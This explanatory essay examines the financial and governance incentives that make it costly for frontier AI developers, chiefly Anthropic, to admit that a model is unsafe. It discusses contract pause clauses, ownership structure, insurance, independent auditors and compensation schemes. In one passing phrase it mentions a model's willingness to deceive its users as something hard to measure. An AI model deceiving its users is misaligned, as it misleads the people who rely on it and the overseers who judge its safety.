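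A safety order wouldn't necessarily be easier to issue after a crash. Investors would have less to lose because share prices would already have fallen, but developers would be short of cash, and unemployed construction workers would want construction to resume. The government might also have rescued some of the companies. If it took shares in return, it would own part of a developer whose models it might later have to take off the market.

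## What would make it cheaper to admit that a system is unsafe?

A company that cares only about money compares the cost of admitting a danger with its own expected loss from keeping quiet. Better contracts and larger cash reserves would make admitting the danger less costly. Compulsory insurance would make silence more expensive, and outside evaluators would estimate the danger in place of people who stand to lose money. Each remedy fails in some cases, and several would only move the loss to another company, which would then have a reason to resist.

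### Contracts with a way out

A pause clause in a take-or-pay contract could let a developer stop paying for up to six months after a serious safety finding.

The supplier would want something in return. Suppose a developer pays $6 billion a year for chips and has a 5 per cent chance each year of needing a six-month pause. If the supplier couldn't rent the chips to anyone else, each pause would cost it $3 billion, or $150 million a year on average. It could cover this by raising the price by 2.5 per cent. The developer would pay slightly more every year, but a pause would cost it $3 billion less.

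A supplier risks less by letting a developer pause its contract while chips are scarce, because it can more easily resell the capacity. In November 2026, an unconfirmed report claimed that Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI would not last beyond the middle of 2027. Elon Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). But if every developer paused at once, nobody would want the spare chips, so suppliers would charge far more for a clause that covered an industry-wide pause.

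The SpaceXAI deal already allows Anthropic to leave, but not before about the end of April 2027 for one contract and the end of June for the other. That would not help with a fault discovered in December 2026. Leaving would also mean giving up the chips permanently, which a company short of computing power would be reluctant to do.

An exit clause also shifts the developer's financial risk to its supplier. SpaceX received 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue from one customer, reportedly Anthropic, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. If a safety finding allowed Anthropic to stop paying, SpaceX would have a strong reason to dispute it. SpaceX might also suspect Anthropic of inventing the problem to get out of the contract when demand was weak. Suppliers would probably insist that an outside body confirm the danger before payments could stop.

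### Cash, debt and spare chips

Cash reserves help most when a pause would otherwise bankrupt the developer. A regulator could require developers to hold enough cash to pay six months of fixed bills without revenue. Anthropic could already do this, so the rule would mainly affect poorer developers. The required reserve would have to grow with a company's commitments. Otherwise, the company could build up the reserve once and then sign more contracts until the reserve no longer covered six months of bills.

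A reserve would help less with a long pause. Anthropic told investors that it must expand its revenue "rapidly" to meet its computing commitments (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

Less debt would give owners less reason to gamble with their lenders' money. A limit on debt would have to cover long take-or-pay contracts as well as loans. These contracts put much the same pressure on a company in trouble, so a limit on loans alone would be easy to avoid. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has warned that slower growth could increase the risk of default under its financing agreements. Lenders could agree to ignore revenue lost through a confirmed safety withdrawal. This would prevent the withdrawal from triggering a default by itself, but Anthropic would still have to find the money for its repayments.

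Anthropic is also trying to move business customers from pay-as-you-go to multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments. In June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, according to Kahn. Such contracts make it cheaper for Anthropic to warn about a danger, because customers who lost interest would still owe the minimums. But customers would be much less likely to owe anything for a model that Anthropic had withdrawn, so the contracts do little to make it cheaper to act on the danger.

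Anthropic could probably move chips from training to serving customers easily, because it manages its computing as a single pool for all kinds of work, as Tom's Hardware reports. But more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Some of those customers might have kept using an older model if no newer one had been available. Still, if rivals kept releasing better models, Anthropic would probably struggle to sell the extra capacity after a few months.

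### Who can overrule Anthropic's shareholders?

A chief executive may refuse to admit a danger because he expects investors to dismiss him for it, even when the company could easily afford the admission. Anthropic has tried to prevent this by separating voting power from investment. The table combines the share classes in Anthropic's prospectus with the board numbers in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

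| Class of share | Who holds it | What it can decide | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Up to 49.9% of ordinary votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of ordinary votes | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of four of the seven directors | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
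| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | None |

Any four of the seven founders can decide how to use the Class F share (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, but if one left, the other six could split evenly over a dangerous and profitable model. Public shareholders would then decide any vote connected with it. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

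Managers, not shareholders, normally decide whether to release a model, and the board can replace those managers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's board, and Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company. The trustees should therefore find it easier than the founders or staff to accept an expensive safety finding. But according to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and both groups have a lot of money in Anthropic shares.

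He also thinks the trust is a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members come from global health, national security, central banking and physics, so they would need someone else to interpret a difficult test result. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

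Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. If shareholders sued over the withdrawal of a profitable model, the directors could cite this duty in their defence. But the duty doesn't compel them to withdraw the model. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce it, so someone injured by Claude couldn't sue under it.

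These arrangements also keep suppliers off the board. Amazon can own at most 12 per cent of Anthropic and has no votes or board seat, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. But Amazon can still enforce its $110 billion contract, whatever the founders decide about safety.

None of this protects a decision from the founders' own financial interests. Amodei held about 237 million shares after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering*. They were worth $19.7 billion at the listing price. If he gives away 80 per cent as he has pledged, he will keep about $3.9 billion. An admission that reduced the share price by a quarter would then cost him about $1 billion and charities about $4 billion. He might mind the charities' loss more than his own, particularly if he expected their work to save lives.

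The founders could reduce their financial stake without losing control. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98 per cent of his shares and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. He would then lose less money by admitting that a system is unsafe, but he would also lose less if a dangerous model ruined the company. His choice would depend more on his judgement and conscience, which is an improvement only if those are good.

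### If every developer slowed down at once

A joint slowdown removes the fear of losing customers to a rival. Suppose delaying a model for six months would cost a developer $6 billion, with $4 billion in sales going to competitors and $2 billion in sales that nobody would make. If all developers delayed their models equally, each would lose only the $2 billion. This helps to explain why Amodei wrote an essay in September 2026 calling for an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, as quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

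But "all developers" has to include the makers of open models. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google slowed down for a year, they could lose most of their lead. Competitors that agree to hold back products may also break American antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's permission.

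Suppliers would still lose sales, and their lobbying could prevent a limit that every developer was willing to accept.

A joint slowdown also does little to help a company admit a fault that only its own product has. If a fault affected Claude alone, OpenAI would have no reason to withdraw its own models and would probably gain customers from Anthropic.

Trout notes that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. That shared risk might lead developers to demand higher standards from one another, but it might also lead them to keep quiet about one another's near misses.

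### Letting someone else judge the danger

NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. The people who make those calls may own shares and may have spent months working on the model. Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work inside the company and can see its unreleased models. They have less reason to explain away a bad result, and they make it harder for managers to hide one.

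Evaluators who only advise can still fail to change what a company does. OpenAI resumed training in October before METR and Redwood Research had verified that it had fixed the weaknesses they found. Evaluators need the power to publish their findings, or a regulator who will act on them. They also need enough time. Anthropic has acknowledged that AI could help produce new models too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly, according to CBS News.

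An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a financial interest too. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three other economists, describes an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For some of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

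The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Pollution is also much easier to measure than a model's willingness to deceive its users. Even so, the experiment suggests that a law requiring audits should not let the developer choose its auditor.

### When do insurers make a company safer?

Compulsory insurance could make a developer pay for a danger before any disaster happens. Suppose a law requires $50 billion of cover, and the insurer estimates a 2 per cent chance each year of a disaster that would use all of it. The premium would have to be at least $1 billion a year. If withdrawing a risky function reduced the chance to 0.5 per cent, the premium could fall to $250 million. A company that had ignored the risk because such a disaster would bankrupt it anyway could now save $750 million a year by withdrawing the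 function.

Insurance can also make companies more careless, because they lose less if something goes wrong. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this carelessness. To prevent losses, an insurer can inspect the company, charge more for dangerous behaviour, leave the company to pay part of each claim, or refuse to insure it.

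The conditions for this are quite demanding. The first is that lawsuits and customers don't already make the company careful enough, which leaves a gap for the insurer to close. Trout thinks this gap is large for AI catastrophes because developers can't pay for all the harm they might cause, they are racing for market share, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

The insurer must then be able to prevent losses and have a reason to do so. Insurers that compete for customers may charge too little, or help a company comply only on paper and hide information. Trout therefore prefers a single specialised insurer for the few leading developers, covering the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, its customers would own it, as in a mutual. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. He also thinks insurance works best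 with liability rules under which victims needn't prove that the developer was careless, or can sue only the developer.

A mutual insurer owned by AI companies should be better at restraining one careless member than at recognising a danger they all share. If Anthropic took reckless risks, OpenAI would have a reason to object, since it would help pay for the damage. But all the owners would lose money if the insurer declared the whole technology too dangerous to insure.

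Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless a law requires it. Insurers would also have to set a price for disasters that have never happened, and no payout would help after human extinction. A developer would have a new reason to hide bad test results, which would raise its premium. The insurer could refuse to pay if it discovered the concealment, but that threat would mean little to a company the disaster had already bankrupted.

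### Paying companies to stop

A government can also pay part of the cost of an admission. When Germany passed a law in 2020 to end coal power by 2038, it promised €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG, the main operators of its lignite (brown coal) plants.

Germany used auctions to close hard coal plants. Owners named the payment they would accept to close, and the lowest offers generally won. In the first auction, owners could ask for up to €165,000 per megawatt of capacity, but the winners accepted an average of about €66,000. The winners included the owner of Moorburg, a Hamburg plant that had opened only five years earlier. An auction makes it harder for companies to exaggerate their losses, but it needs enough bidders to compete. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a government would probably have to negotiate with them, as Germany did with its lignite companies.

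Investors may count on compensation long before they get it. Suphi Sen and Marie-Theres von Schickfus studied an earlier German plan in *Climate policy, stranded assets, and investors' expectations* (2020). In 2015, the government proposed a levy on old coal plants, then replaced it with a plan to pay lignite operators to take some plants out of the market. Power companies' share prices did not fall significantly when the government proposed the levy, but they fell when doubts arose over whether European rules on state aid would allow the payments. Sen and von Schickfus concluded that investors recognised the risk of stranded assets but expected compensation. Share prices might also have held up at first because investors thought the levy would never pass, but that wouldn't explain the later fall.

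If investors expect compensation, they may build more of what the government wants to limit. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will earn $13 billion if training continues, or $5 billion if the government stops it. If each outcome is equally likely, the data centre will earn $9 billion on average, which is less than it costs, so investors shouldn't build it. But if they expect the government to cover the $8 billion difference, they can count on $13 billion and will build. Any expected compensation above $2 billion would make building profitable on average. A later safety order would then strand more data centres and cost taxpayers more.

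Some AI companies have already raised the idea of a government rescue, according to Ramzanali. If a government compensated a company for withdrawing a dangerous model, it would also be rewarding that company over a rival that had spent more to make its model safe.

A government could reduce the incentive to build data centres by paying only for those that existed before a fixed date, and covering part of their cost but no lost profits. This would work only if investors believed the government would keep to the date.
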